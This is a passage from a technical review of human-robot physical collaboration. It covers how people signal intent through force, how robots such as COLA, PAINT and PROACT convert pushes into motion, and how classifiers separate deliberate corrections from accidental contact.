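The teacher's metronome specified only how often the novice should step, but the novices she slowed also shortened their steps by 28%, and their walking speed fell by about half. People usually change the length and frequency of their steps together, so the novices seem to have shortened their steps out of habit. The researchers could not determine which of these quantities either partner was controlling. The shorter steps did no harm in the experiment because nobody wanted step length to stay the same, but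 someone lowering a cup may care a good deal about what else changes.

The novices also had two advantages over a robot. They knew in advance that a force might be a suggestion, and they had agreed to follow it. The teacher could also see where they were going, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work if she couldn't.

### What sight adds

In *Trends in Haptic Communication of Human-Human Dyads*, Jensen, Salmon and Killpack (2021) studied 21 pairs carrying a 1.2 m board that weighed about 10 kg with its sensors. A tablet showed the leader where the board had to go, and the follower had to work it out. In half the trials, the follower wore a blindfold and neither partner could speak. Touch alone was enough to complete the tasks, but these trials took significantly longer. Even so, participants gave an average rating of 4.0 out of 5 to the statement that they could do the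 task as effectively when their partner was blindfolded.

Some of the difficulty arises because the same push on a long object can have two meanings. A leader who pushes one end of the board to the left may want both people to sidestep left or may want the board to pivot around the follower. Jensen and colleagues cite earlier research that found no significant difference between the forces people used for these two requests. In their own sidestepping task, the board hardly turned when the follower could see, but its angle varied noticeably when the follower was blindfolded.

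In *Understanding human co-manipulation via motion and haptic information*, Shaw, Salmon and Killpack (2025) looked more closely at the claim that touch is sufficient by testing each direction of movement and rotation separately. Sixteen teams moved a 25 kg table while wearing virtual reality headsets, which showed the goal only to the leader except in trials where both people led. People could convey some movements by touch but not others.

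Force is even harder to interpret when it has more than one source. In Tatti and Baud-Bovy (2018), *Force sharing and other collaborative strategies in a dyadic force perception task*, 16 pairs gripped opposite ends of a bar while a device pushed it towards one of them with up to 1.5 N of force. Both had to say which way the device was pushing. Each person felt the device's force combined with their partner's, so if one of them absorbed the whole push, the other felt nothing. Several pairs came close to this. The people who felt almost no force still did better than chance, and their answers followed the bar's tiny movements more closely than the force on their hands.

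Pairs did better when they had to agree on an answer. They negotiated by pressing buttons and seeing each other's choices on a screen, and the partner who had felt less of the force tended to switch answers more often. They shared the force on the bar in the same way as before, so the improvement came from the on-screen negotiation. A robot that senses both a hand on its cup and the tabletop beneath it faces a similar ambiguity, and it might also do better by checking its interpretation through a channel other than force.

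### Partners with different routes

In all these experiments, the less informed partner had no reason to object to what the other wanted. Chackochan and Sanguineti (2019), in *Incomplete information about the partner affects the development of collaborative strategies*, gave partners goals that partly conflicted. Two people who could not see each other moved their hands, joined by a virtual spring of 150 N/m, between the same start and end points, 10 cm apart. Each had to pass through a different via-point, one below the straight route near the start and the other above it near the end, and saw only their own. They scored more for passing close to their own via-point and for keeping the force between them low.

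The experiment had 15 pairs in three groups of five. The first group could only feel the force. The second also saw an arrow showing the force's size and direction, and the third saw the partner's cursor. Over 120 training movements, pairs in every group reduced the force and moved closer to each other's via-points. The cursor group learned fastest and had the best final scores, while the force-only group learned slowest.

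Chackochan and Sanguineti compared the final movements with two simulated strategies. In the first, the partners reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing their own movement alone. They passed through both via-points together, with little force between them. In the second, each partner planned as though acting alone, led the way through their own via-point, and let the other pull them through the other via-point.

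Pairs who could see each other came closer to the equilibrium. Pairs who had only touch looked more like people taking turns to lead, although the difference between groups was significant at only one of the two via-points. Each group had only five pairs, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily.

*Learning acquisition of consistent leader–follower relationships depends on implicit haptic interactions* seems to contradict this. It found that pairs keeping a simulated beam level developed clear roles only when the haptic feedback was strong, whereas in the via-point experiment roles faded as information improved. The most likely explanation is that the roles served different purposes. The pairs with the beam had a common goal and many equally good ways to reach it, so having a leader was one way to choose among them. The pairs with different via-points took turns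 because they knew too little to plan around each other.

People can reach a workable compromise with a partner whose goal they never identify. When Chackochan and Sanguineti asked participants what they thought their partner had been doing, the participants gave no consistent answer. Chackochan and Sanguineti also reproduced the learning with simulated players that estimated the partner's likely action from the previous trial and used that estimate to plan their own, without modeling the partner's goal.

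A robot that learned in this way might carry the cup along a path the person tolerates. It would have no basis for choosing a new path if someone moved the lamp, because it would have learned what the person does but not why. The instructions also rewarded low force, which encouraged both partners to compromise. A person correcting a robot has no such instructions and may reasonably expect the robot to do all the adjusting.

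### Partners with different speeds

*How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction* compared four accounts of how naturally fast and slow partners settle on a common pace when a virtual band joins their wrists:

| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps to their own plan | Large forces, which grow with the difference in speed | Forces were small and showed no significant relationship to the difference |
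| One partner leads and the other follows | The pair moves at the leader's solo pace | Without added resistance, pairs moved faster than either partner alone |
| The partners negotiate an average of their plans | The pair's pace lies between the two solo paces | The same result counts against this |
| Both change their plans in response to the link | The pair's pace can lie outside the range of the solo paces | Consistent with the results |

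For the longest movements without resistance, the slower partners typically took 30% less time in pairs than alone, and the faster partners 20% less. Pairs could not have beaten both solo paces by following one partner's pace or averaging the two. With resistance, pairs moved at about the faster partner's solo pace.

The slower partner still largely determined how fast a pair was compared with other pairs. Their solo speed predicted the pair's speed in five of six conditions, while the faster partner's predicted it in only one. The researchers suggest that people are unsure when their partner will move, and that the effects of this uncertainty build up during a movement, which gives both partners a reason to finish sooner. The slower partner then limits how much the pair can speed up.

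The evidence against a single leader or a simple average is fairly strong where pairs moved faster than either member alone. It is weaker where it relies on the faster partner's speed not predicting the pair's, because the sample was so small. The favoured explanation also faced an easier test than its rivals, because the researchers designed its model to reproduce patterns they had already observed. With the soft band, that model's typical error in predicting movement times was about a fifth smaller than that of a model in which the faster partner leads, but with the stiff band it was a third larger.

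These results complicate any attempt to learn a person's preferred pace by moving with them. A robot that recorded a linked pair's pace would have measured a pace that neither person chose when alone. The link can also change the preference itself, at least for a while, since the slower partners kept their new speed through 100 further movements after the researchers removed the band. Only one of the 20 participants realised that a person was at the other end. Most thought they were interacting with a robot or a version of themselves, so the effect may well carry over to real robots.

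It can be hard to tell who is leading, even when an experimenter assigns the roles. When the dance teacher was slowing a novice down, the novice's body moved about a tenth of a second ahead of hers, and when she was speeding the novice up, hers moved slightly ahead. Researchers often infer who is leading from who moves first or from the direction of the force. Here, going by who moved first would have identified the novice as the leader whenever the teacher wanted to go slower. A robot that yielded only to a partner who moved ahead of it could make the same mistake with someone who was holding it back.

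### What makes a force readable

Intention seems much easier to read by force when there are fewer possible meanings. The followers in Mojtahedi's study chose from 12 directions and took nearly half a minute, while the dancers had three options and about a second for each. The comparison is loose, since the tasks differ in other ways and the dancers could correct a misstep as they went. But it suggests why a robot with a short list of plausible targets should do better than one that considers every point in the room.

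Practice helps partly by reducing the number of possible goals a follower has to consider. In the board-carrying experiment, the median time fell from 9.9 seconds on the first attempt at a task to 7.9 on the second and 7.0 on the third. Jensen and colleagues attribute this to partners getting used to each other and to the tasks. Some followers reported that they had worked out the goals from earlier attempts, from the obstacles and from lines on the floor, so not all of the improvement came from a better understanding of force.

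*Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* draws on a distinction between two kinds of human communication. In coded communication, the receiver decodes a signal using rules that both sides share. In inferential communication, the receiver works out what the sender intends from the evidence the sender provides. Trained dancers have something close to a code, but most people who push a robot have none, so the robot must infer their intent unless its designers teach them what particular pushes will do.

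It also helps when partners have time to respond to each other. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, asked 17 pairs to judge which of two pictures contained an odd item. When partners disagreed, they had to settle on an answer without speaking, by moving linked handles to the left or right. This took them 2.9 seconds on average, compared with about 14 seconds for pairs who talked in a similar earlier experiment. It still took more than three times as long as an individual decision, which suggests they were negotiating and not just following whoever pulled first.

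Partners of similar ability made better joint decisions than the better of the two did alone. The results fitted a model in which partners give more weight to the more confident answer, so Pezzulo and colleagues conclude that people conveyed their confidence through the speed and force of their movements. The partner whose answer was chosen had pushed harder, with a peak force of 0.75 N against 0.43 N. Early movement mattered even more, as the first side that either handle moved 5% of the way towards matched the final choice 88.5% of the time.

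Partners of very different ability did worse together than the better one did alone. This is a concern for physical correction because the person may know far more than the robot about what is wrong. The robot also usually moves first, since its arm is already following its planned path when the person reaches out to stop it.

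## How do robots turn a push or pull into motion?

A robot that helps someone carry a load can follow the person without having a plan of its own. It waits for a push or pull and moves in response at once, without trying to learn what the person generally prefers. Admittance control uses a fixed rule: the harder the person pushes or pulls, the faster the robot moves. Newer robots learn the rule in simulation, and some also predict where their partner is going.

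### From joint angles to walking

A humanoid holding one end of a stretcher has to detect its partner's pull while its own steps shake the load. *Robots Taking Initiative in Collaborative Object Manipulation* (2023) explains that this is difficult because disagreement shows up in the forces the partners exert against each other, which don't move the object, and changes in grip and the rhythm of walking produce similar forces. The robot therefore also needs to consider how the object is moving.

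*COLA* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a humanoid that carries loads with a human partner and has no force sensor. Each motor pulls its joint towards a target angle, roughly as a spring would. When the partner pulls on the load, the arm joints settle slightly off target, and the size of the gap indicates the force. A neural network, called a policy, receives the last 25 sets of joint angles and velocities, along with the body's orientation and the network's own earlier commands, and outputs new target angles for 29 joints. A pull changes the joint readings, and the policy responds with commands that make the robot walk, although no number in the system explicitly represents the partner's force.

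The policy learned this in three stages, all in simulation. Du and colleagues first trained a controller to walk and to hold its hands in a given position while forces disturbed them. They then placed an object in the robot's hands and attached the object's far end to a moving body that stood in for the person. A "teacher" network, which received the object's true position and speed, learned to adjust the controller's movements. It earned more reward for matching the speed of the far end, and less when the object tilted or the stand-in had to pull harder. Finally, a "student" network learned to reproduce the teacher's movements using only the robot's readings.

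In simulation, the student's speed differed from its partner's by 0.109 m/s on average, and the stand-in exerted an average horizontal force of 14.6 N. A version that also received a velocity command did only slightly better, with an error of 0.102 m/s.

When the force on its palm rose steadily over ten seconds, the robot began to follow only above about 15 N, and used smaller forces as cues for keeping its balance. A force of 10 N, the size of the push on the coffee cup, would not have made it walk, whereas the dance teacher changed novices' steps with 2 or 3 N. The robot follows a pull on its hand but braces against a push on its torso. Bracing helps it stay upright but would frustrate someone trying to move it out of the way.

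Du and colleagues asked 23 people to watch shuffled videos online and rate the robot out of 5. It scored 3.96 for both smoothness and keeping the load level, compared with 3.09 for a network trained without a teacher. The participants never touched the robot, so their ratings are weak evidence of how it feels to work with.

### Why a light touch is hard to read

In *PAINT*, Cao, An and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to estimate its partner's force from recent joint readings and to walk at a speed proportional to that force, with 1 m/s for every 40 N. Someone who wants to walk at 0.7 m/s therefore has to keep pulling with 28 N for the whole journey.

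Making the robot more sensitive would let people push with less force, but lighter pushes are harder to distinguish from errors in the force estimates, and those errors would also change the robot's speed more. In simulation, the errors averaged about 3 N with a 2 kg load and 8 N with an 8 kg load. At 40 N per m/s, an 8 N error changes the robot's speed by 0.2 m/s. If the robot needed only 10 N per m/s, the same error would change its speed by 0.8 m/s, which is more than the speed the person wanted.

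Song and colleagues addressed this by having the robot keep moving after the force fades, since their simulated partner pushes less as the robot complies. Their teacher network receives the force at its grip and the object's motion, but not the velocity the partner intends. During training, however, it is penalized whenever its velocity command differs from that intended velocity. This extra penalty, called an auxiliary loss, measures the error in the command itself, while the ordinary reward measures only how well the resulting motion turned out. The teacher thus learns to maintain a command after the force that prompted it has gone.

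A student network then controls the simulated robot, while the teacher supplies the correct command for each situation the student gets into. The student learns to produce these commands from about 0.6 seconds of the robot's own readings.

Song and colleagues tested the result with a simulated person who wanted to move a 5 kg load at 0.7 m/s. During steady walking, the person exerted an average of 3.9 N with the new robot, compared with 30.3 N with a force-scaled robot modelled on PAINT and 24.0 N with one that calculated the force from a model of its own dynamics. The new robot also stayed closer to the desired speed. A force of 3.9 N is about as large as PAINT's average error with a 4 kg load, so a robot that used only the current force could easily fail to distinguish it from noise.

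These figures come from five simulated trials per system. Song and colleagues also had a real humanoid work with a human partner to carry an object through a doorway and tip out a container, but they measured guiding force only in simulation.

The new robot also stopped in a shorter distance, 33 cm compared with 45 to 47 cm, but the test probably exaggerates this advantage. The simulated person built up force over time to correct a persistent error, and that force took time to fade after the person wanted to stop, whereas a real person can just stop pulling. This delay would have most affected the robots that needed the most force.

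If a robot's speed scales with the force applied to it, a person can stop it by letting go. A robot that keeps walking as the force fades can't treat the absence of force as a command to stop, because a person who is satisfied with its motion also exerts almost no force.

### Anticipating the partner

In *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026) trained a system called PROACT on recordings of 31 pairs of people carrying a 27 kg object like a stretcher. PROACT uses the object's last three seconds of motion and a planned route to predict how a human pair would move the object over the next second. The robot uses the first step of this prediction as its default motion and adds a correction based on the force at its gripper, ignoring forces below 5 N. It makes a new prediction 20 times a second.

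The person therefore has to communicate only the difference between what the robot predicts and what they want, so a weak signal is enough when the prediction is good.

Six members of the research group each carried a 3.75 kg container around corners with a wheeled robot, for a total of 108 trials. Yang and Mavrogiannis compared three ways of choosing the robot's default motion, all with the same correction for force:

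| Default motion | Average force | Work done through the contact | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the robot only yields to force | 13.4 N | 115 J | 20.1 s |
| A hand-designed planner that follows the route | 9.3 N | 59 J | 18.8 s |
| PROACT's prediction | 8.2 N | 47 J | 17.5 s |

PROACT reduced the work by 59% compared with the robot that only yielded. The hand-designed planner achieved about four-fifths of that reduction, so most of the benefit seems to come from knowing the route. The human examples may help further, but results varied widely among the six participants, all from the same lab.

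Some independent evidence supports predicting from motion. When Shaw and colleagues analysed human teams moving a table, the table's velocity was usually a better guide to its direction of travel than any measure of force. The exceptions included the start and end of a movement, when the table was moving slowly. A robot that predicts from motion therefore has the least information when a person wants to start or stop.

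### When the prediction is wrong

People make wrong predictions too. In the table experiment, when only the leader knew the goal, almost all teams could raise or lower the table, but they tilted it end to end successfully in only 34 to 50% of attempts. A leader who lifts one end could want to raise the table or tilt it. Shaw and colleagues suggest that followers assume the table should stay level, which makes the rarer request, tilting, much harder to communicate.

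*Human-robot planar co-manipulation of extended objects* (Mielke, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes how people recover from such mistakes. In videos of pairs carrying a board, followers often began to turn when the leader wanted to sidestep. The leader then pushed on one side of the board to twist it, and the follower changed direction. Rysbek and Oh (2023) write in *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation* that people use this sort of back-and-forth to resolve conflicts and decide who leads.

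With PROACT, the person can still override the predicted motion by pushing against it. Suppose PROACT predicts that the container should move at 0.5 m/s, but the person wants to stop. With the controller's damping of 25 N·s/m, the person has to push back with at least 12.5 N to cancel the predicted motion. That is close to the average force people used to move the robot without prediction. The prediction should weaken as the container slows, because it depends on recent motion.

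The robot may also be slow to detect an objection. PROACT removes noise from its force readings with a filter that starts to weaken signals at 0.8 Hz. The filter removes about 60% to 90% of the signal between 2 and 7 Hz, the band in which people pushing a slider seemed to influence each other.

Predictions can also reinforce a robot's own mistakes. PROACT and the hand-designed planner each failed once when the container started to oscillate and the suction gripper lost hold of it. Yang and Mavrogiannis suggest that the gripper's soft cups produced false force readings, and that the robot swayed in response. The predictor then treated the swaying as part of the container's motion and may have helped keep it going.

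In all the trials, the person and robot shared a goal and a route, so the results don't show how hard it would be to take the container somewhere else.

Reducing force might also make a robot less pleasant to work with. Mielke and colleagues had 16 students carry a board with a robot that used two different controllers. One switched to a fixed speed when the torque (twisting force) passed a threshold, while the other predicted the next quarter of a second from past motion alone. The predictive controller took about the same time, with smaller changes in torque, but the students rated it lower for using a good amount of force (2.81 against 3.44 out of 5). Mielke and colleagues infer that people need to feel appropriate forces to find a robot intuitive. The evidence is thin because this was the only one of 12 questions with a significant difference (p = 0.04).

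### How much change does a hard push ask for?

If a robot already has a plan, a person may only need to nudge it occasionally. *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2025) describes a planner for a robot arm that helps people take computers apart. A brief touch anywhere on the arm bends its path around an obstacle its camera missed, and the arm then continues to its original goal.

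The software estimates the force from the joint torques and shifts the path in the direction of the force by

d = αF · 16ξ²(1 − ξ)²

Here F is the size of the force and α is a constant that converts newtons into metres. ξ runs from 0 to 1 along the affected part of the path, so the detour starts at zero, reaches αF halfway along and returns to zero. The length of the affected part is also proportional to the force. Doubling the force therefore makes the detour twice as wide and twice as long, up to the planner's limits, but holding a steady push for longer does not make it any larger.

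One sideways touch sent the arm around an upright computer case, and in another test one upward touch sent it over a case lying flat. In a third test, the operator touched the arm earlier, and the new path still risked a collision. The operator added a second touch and then a deliberately strong third one, which pushed the path farther out than necessary and delayed its return. A fourth touch, directed downwards, brought the arm back towards its goal sooner.

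The operator made the third touch strong on purpose, so the test shows what happens when people push too hard, but not how often they do so by mistake. Someone might push hard because they are alarmed, in a hurry or strong, but the planner treats any hard push as a request for a wider and longer detour. A person also can't ask for a wide, short detour with one touch, even if the obstacle requires one. Song, Liang and Zheng currently set the planner's sensitivity by hand and hope to adapt it to each user.

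The size of a force depends on the robot as well as the person. In the simulated carrying test, the same desire to move at 0.7 m/s produced about 4 N with one robot and 30 N with another. The same force can also have very different effects:

| System | Effect of a steady 10 N |
|---|---|
| COLA | The robot does not start to follow |
| PAINT | The robot aims to walk at 25 cm/s |
| PROACT | The robot adds up to 40 cm/s to its predicted motion |
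| Contact-based planner | The arm makes a detour whose width and length depend on hand-set constants |

In the disassembly tests, the direction of a touch was a better guide than its size, since both single touches sent the arm the right way. If the arm went too far, the operator could see that and touch it again. But the planner treats every contact it detects as a correction, so an accidental brush from an elbow would also reroute the arm if it was firm enough.

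## Can a robot tell a deliberate push from an accidental one?

A robot that obeys accidental contact moves the cup somewhere nobody wanted it. It can also dismiss a real correction as a bump. To avoid both mistakes, engineers have built classifiers, programs that sort each contact into a category, often using only force measurements.

### Cues in the force

The most common cue is how fast the force rises. A person who grips the robot's gripper and presses down usually builds up force gradually, whereas the force rises abruptly when the robot's moving arm hits someone's elbow. Suppose both contacts reach 10 N, but the hand takes half a second and the elbow takes 20 milliseconds. The force then rises at 20 N per second for the hand and 500 N per second for the elbow, so any threshold between those rates would separate them.

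The same difference appears as frequency. A rise that lasts half a second resembles half a cycle of a 1 Hz wave, and a rise that lasts 20 milliseconds resembles half a cycle of a 25 Hz wave. Kouris, Dimeas and Aspragathos (2018), in *A Frequency Domain Approach for Contact Type Distinction in Human-Robot Collaboration*, based their classifier on this. The software takes the latest stretch of force readings, splits it into waves of different frequencies with a Fourier transform, and adds up the sizes of the waves within a chosen band:

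A(t) = Σ |F(ω, t)|, for ω from ω_min to ω_max

It then checks how fast this total is growing, dA/dt. An earlier version looked for high-frequency components directly. Bargsten and Kirchner (2023) explain in *Actuator-level motion and contact episode learning and classification using adaptive resonance theory* that the change was meant to shorten the delay after an impact.

*Fast Contact Detection and Classification for Kinesthetic Teaching in Robots* (Salt Ducaju, Olofsson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kouris's group used the frequency cue to classify contacts in less than 10 milliseconds. But Kouris's group measured force in a single direction, with a separate sensor between the robot's wrist and a handle. When Salt Ducaju and colleagues tried the cue on a compliant arm with only its built-in joint torque sensors, a deliberate push produced a spike in the same frequency band as a collision.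 They kept using the cue to detect contact but stopped relying on it to classify the contact.

Part of the problem may be that estimating force from joint torques smooths the signal. Lippi and colleagues, for example, used a gain of 50 per second in their momentum residual. With that gain, the force estimate is only about 3.7 N when a 20-millisecond bump peaks at 10 N, so the bump looks gentler than it was.

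Speed also doesn't reliably distinguish the most urgent corrections from accidental contact. Someone who sees a robot about to tip coffee onto a laptop will grab the gripper fast, and the force may rise much as it does in a collision.

Duration is another cue, because a bump is often shorter than a correction. Salt Ducaju and colleagues report that one earlier method, which used data from the whole contact, classified 97.8% of contacts correctly, though with only one operator. But a robot that waits for the contact to end before classifying it cannot respond while the person is pushing.

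The direction of the force is available sooner. Salt Ducaju and colleagues reasoned that a fixed obstacle can only push against the robot's motion. If the force pushes the arm the way it is already going, their program labels the contact as human. Otherwise, it labels the contact a collision if the force is nearly in line with the motion. They tested this on an arm fitting a peg into a hole while four people helped it or pulled it off course. The program correctly labelled 93.3% of 120 collisions and 88.9% of 90 deliberate contacts.

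The rule depends on the fact that all of those collisions were between the robot and a fixed object. With the coffee arm, it would get two ordinary cases wrong. A person who puts a hand in front of the gripper to stop it pushes straight against its motion, so the program would classify this as a collision. Someone who backs into the arm from behind pushes it in the direction it is already moving, so the program would classify this as help.

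A pull is better evidence of intent than a push. In *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots*, Mohammad, Schappler and Ortmaier (2023) assume that unwanted contacts push on a robot and do not pull it. A sleeve caught on the gripper would be an exception.

### Hands and elbows

The location of a contact probably reveals more about the purpose of a deliberate push than about whether the push was deliberate, because someone can accidentally bump either the gripper or the rest of the arm. Lippi and colleagues treat a deliberate push on the gripper as a correction to the task. If someone pushes elsewhere on the arm, the joints rearrange while the gripper carries on.

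Tactile skin also measures the shape of the contact. Albini and Cannata (2020), in *Pressure distribution classification and segmentation of human hands*, covered a robot's forearm with 768 pressure sensors and converted each contact into a flat greyscale image of the pressure. They scaled every image to its own highest pressure, so a light grip looked the same as a firm one of the same shape. Ninety people grasped, twisted, pushed and pulled the forearm, which gave 1,710 images of hands. Another 1,820 images came from contact with objects and other body parts, such as shoulders and backs.

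A neural network trained on some of these people correctly classified 97.8% of the images from the rest. This result measures how well the network recognises hands, not how well it recognises intent. Albini and Cannata state that they assume people use their hands for voluntary contact, but that assumption can fail. A person reaching for the sugar can hit the arm with a hand by accident, and a person with both hands full can nudge it on purpose with a hip. The person who uses the arm as a handrail grips it with the whole hand, but only for support.

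The images also came from the moment in each contact when the most sensors were active. A robot can identify that moment only afterwards, so a classifier running live would sometimes have to work from a partial handprint.

### Two networks trained on one person

Lippi and colleagues trained recurrent neural networks to learn which cues to use. These networks retain information from earlier readings, so they can respond to how a force develops. A detection network decides whether a person is touching the robot. If so, a recognition network decides whether the contact is deliberate or accidental. The detection network receives only the overall size of the person's estimated torque, and the recognition network only the overall size of the estimated wrench. Because neither receives the direction, they could not learn a rule like the one for the peg and the hole.

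The recordings came from one person, who touched different parts of a Kinova arm deliberately and "accidentally" while it moved through free space. The detection network trained on about 14 and a half minutes of readings and the recognition network on just over five. Each set was split evenly between its two categories. The researchers then tested the networks on the same person and on four new people:

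| Share of samples that the recognition network labelled correctly | Person who supplied the training data | Four new people |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate contact | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Accidental contact | 76.7% | 65.7% |

For new people, the network missed about a third of the accidental samples. The detection network also missed about 13% of the samples in which a new person was touching the robot.

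These percentages count samples taken every 0.02 seconds, not whole contacts. A one-second push contributes 50 samples, so long contacts count for more than short ones. Some of the early samples are likely to be misclassified because the network needs several readings before it can classify anything, so the share of contacts that the robot eventually gets right could be higher than these figures. In a live demonstration, the networks recognised a deliberate push within a second, which is fast enough for someone guiding the arm by hand. But an arm moving at 25 cm per second could travel up to 25 cm in that time.

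### The same classifier in two kitchens

When the recognition network was tested on new people, 85.2% of the samples it labelled deliberate were deliberate. (The paper reports 81.2%, but its counts give the higher figure.) Of all the samples in the test, 69% were deliberate. A different mix of contacts would change the 85.2% figure a great deal, even if the network performed just as well.

We can see how much by imagining two kitchens with 1,000 contacts each, and assuming the rates for new people apply to whole contacts. In one, a cook works closely with the robot and one contact in ten is accidental. The other is cramped and busy, and nine in ten are accidental.

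| Of 1,000 contacts | One in ten accidental | Nine in ten accidental |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, labelled deliberate | 799 | 89 |
| Deliberate, labelled accidental | 101 | 11 |
| Accidental, labelled accidental | 66 | 591 |
| Accidental, labelled deliberate | 34 | 309 |
| **Share of "accidental" labels that are wrong** | **60%** | **2%** |
| **Share of "deliberate" labels that are wrong** | **4%** | **78%** |

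In the cook's kitchen, most of the contacts that the robot labels accidental are deliberate pushes, so if it backs away from them, it is mostly backing away from someone trying to correct it. In the busy kitchen, most of the contacts it labels deliberate are accidental bumps, so a robot that learned preferences from them would learn mainly from contacts that weren't meant to correct it.

The paper does not label the axes of its results table. The rates above are calculated with the rows as the true categories. If the columns are the true categories instead, the network recognised 85.2% of deliberate samples and 72.6% of accidental ones, and the two large error shares become 65% and 74%, which leaves the same problem.

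A better classifier would help, but it would have to be much better. In the busy kitchen, the robot would need to recognise about 90% of accidents for even half of its "deliberate" labels to be right. If engineers know how common accidents are in a given place, they can also adjust the threshold for calling a contact deliberate, but raising it makes the robot miss more real corrections.

A person can also tell the robot when to expect corrections. *MOMO* (2026), a system for teaching and adjusting robot skills, has a mode for detecting physical corrections. In this mode, it disables the robot's collision stop, which would otherwise interrupt the person's attempts to correct the arm, and ignores estimated forces below 7 N. The robot in effect assumes that contact is deliberate, which is sensible when someone has just switched the mode on to push the arm, but less so if they forget to switch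 it off.

### How researchers produce accidents

All of this assumes that the data is labeled correctly. Training a classifier requires recorded accidents, but a person who bumps a robot for an experiment knows that the bump is coming. Lippi and colleagues say little about how they produced their accidental contacts.

In *Detection of Collaboration and Collision Events during Contact Task Execution*, Franzel, Eiband and Lee had a robot hit a human-like dummy on the arm, shoulder and head to train a classifier to tell deliberate contact from collisions. The classifier used features such as velocity, frequency content and the energy passing between the robot and whatever touched it, calculated over 0.17-second windows. The researchers then asked people to interact with the robot while it moved a paint roller across a table. Each person made 20 deliberate contacts and staged 20 collisions, either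 by running a hand, arm or elbow into the robot or by letting the roller trap a hand against the table.

The classifier correctly identified 92.5% of the contacts made by a person who had helped produce the training data, and 84.4% of those made by four new people. These figures count whole contacts, so they are not directly comparable with those of Lippi and colleagues. Most of the drop came from collisions the classifier failed to recognise. Franzel and colleagues suggest that the new people hit the robot cautiously because people naturally avoid hurting themselves.

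If that explanation is right, some of the classifier's mistakes are actually labeling errors. A careful bump that someone makes on purpose is a gentle deliberate push, so the classifier was arguably correct to call it one. But the drop could also come from ordinary differences between people, since the recognition network in the Kinova experiment did worse on new people's deliberate contacts too.

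Other researchers rely on acting. To record collisions for *LiHRA* (2025), a dataset for testing systems that monitor risk around robots, researchers told an actor to behave as though the robot had hit them by accident. Someone acting distracted may still brace for the impact.

Staged accidents may make classifiers look better or worse than they would be in a kitchen. Collisions with a dummy are clean and sharp, which probably makes them easier to recognise than most real bumps. Cautious volunteers produce soft collisions, which may be harder to recognise. Neither reproduces the strong, sustained force of a hand when someone slips, grabs the arm and hangs on. The deliberate contacts in these experiments are also staged. People push because a researcher has asked them to, often when the robot is doing nothing wrong, and they may push differently when they are worried that it will spill their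 coffee.

Better labels would require recording people working around a robot for weeks and asking them about each contact soon afterwards. This would be slow, and a well-run workplace would produce few hard collisions.

### What newer classifiers sort

Several recent classifiers use categories other than deliberate and accidental. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) sorts brief pushes on a robot arm into five requests: move this way, keep a larger distance, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. The program uses the size and direction of the force and where on the arm it acts, and compares its direction with the directions to two possible targets. Its macro-F1 score was 0.904 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that category, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories.

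This classification describes a push in much more detail than "deliberate" does. But none of the five categories is "accident", so any bump that lasts long enough to register will be classified as one of the requests. For example, an elbow that accidentally pushes the arm towards the other target could be classified as a request to switch.

Combining touch and motion sensors can also give high scores. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) reports an F1 score of 95.6% on recorded data. However, its classifier did less well on pulling, squeezing and pushing, the actions that largely make up physical corrections. It also responded with some delay when running live, partly because people took time to react and reach the moving robot.

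Another approach is to identify what the robot touched. The classifier in *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) uses the robot's built-in sensors to tell whether it touched a person, a soft object or a hard object, and was right 91% of the time in live tests. This could stop a robot from mistaking contact with the edge of a table for a correction. But the classifier can't tell a hand from an elbow, because it labels both as a person.

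Some safety systems respond to contact without distinguishing deliberate from accidental touch. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann, 2026) reports that collaborative robots in industry usually stop at any contact they detect. The paper's alternative method estimates the force of the impact from the speed and effective mass of the part of the robot that was hit, and the robot continues if the estimate is below a safety limit. This raised productivity by more than 45% in a mock pick-and-place task. It would be a poor rule for handling corrections, because if a person laid a hand on a slow arm to stop it, the robot would classify the contact as a harmless impact and keep moving.

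A robot may also have to act before any classifier can finish. In *ReflexArc* (2026), a humanoid wearing a suit of tactile sensors pulls away from hazardous contact within 10 milliseconds. Such contact becomes clearly distinguishable only two or three sensor readings after it starts, too late to avoid the peak pressure. The robot therefore reacts to the first reading, when it mainly has to distinguish contact from vibration in the suit.

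### Deliberate contact that isn't a correction

Even a perfect classifier of deliberate and accidental contact would leave out much of what a robot needs to know. Whether a person meant to touch the robot is one question, and whether they want it to do something different is another:

| Contact | Did the person mean to touch the robot? | Do they want it to change what it is doing? |
|---|---|---|
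| Pressing the cup lower | Yes | Yes |
| Patting the arm in thanks | Yes | No |
| Holding the arm as a handrail | Yes | Only to keep it still |
| Brushing past it | No | Usually not |
| Getting a hand trapped under it | No | Yes, at once |

People sometimes touch a robot deliberately without meaning to correct it. In *Requirement-Driven Design of Whole-Body Social Tactile Sensing via Virtual Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people in virtual reality touched a humanoid to get its attention, to correct its arm, and to thank it for baking a cake. A classifier that only separates deliberate from accidental touches would label all three "deliberate", though only the second is a correction.

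A trapped hand is the most worrying case, because the person did not intend the contact but badly needs the robot to respond. The contact force may also be steady and long-lasting, like that of deliberate guidance. *SafePR* (2025) treats clamping as a separate category for parallel robots, whose several legs can close on a hand. A neural network correctly identified 80% of clamping cases and 85% of collisions in a robot posture it had not trained on.

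A contact can also start as an accident and become deliberate. For example, someone might bump the robot's arm, notice that the cup is about to hit the lamp, and push the arm down. A classifier that decides at the first touch will miss the correction, which is the most important part. Even when the whole push is a deliberate correction, the person may not have intended every change it makes.

### Agreeing on signals in advance

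People and robot designers can avoid much of this guesswork by agreeing on what particular touches mean. The high-resolution arm that recognises letters and digits drawn on its surface can also use patches of its ordinary casing as virtual buttons and sliders.

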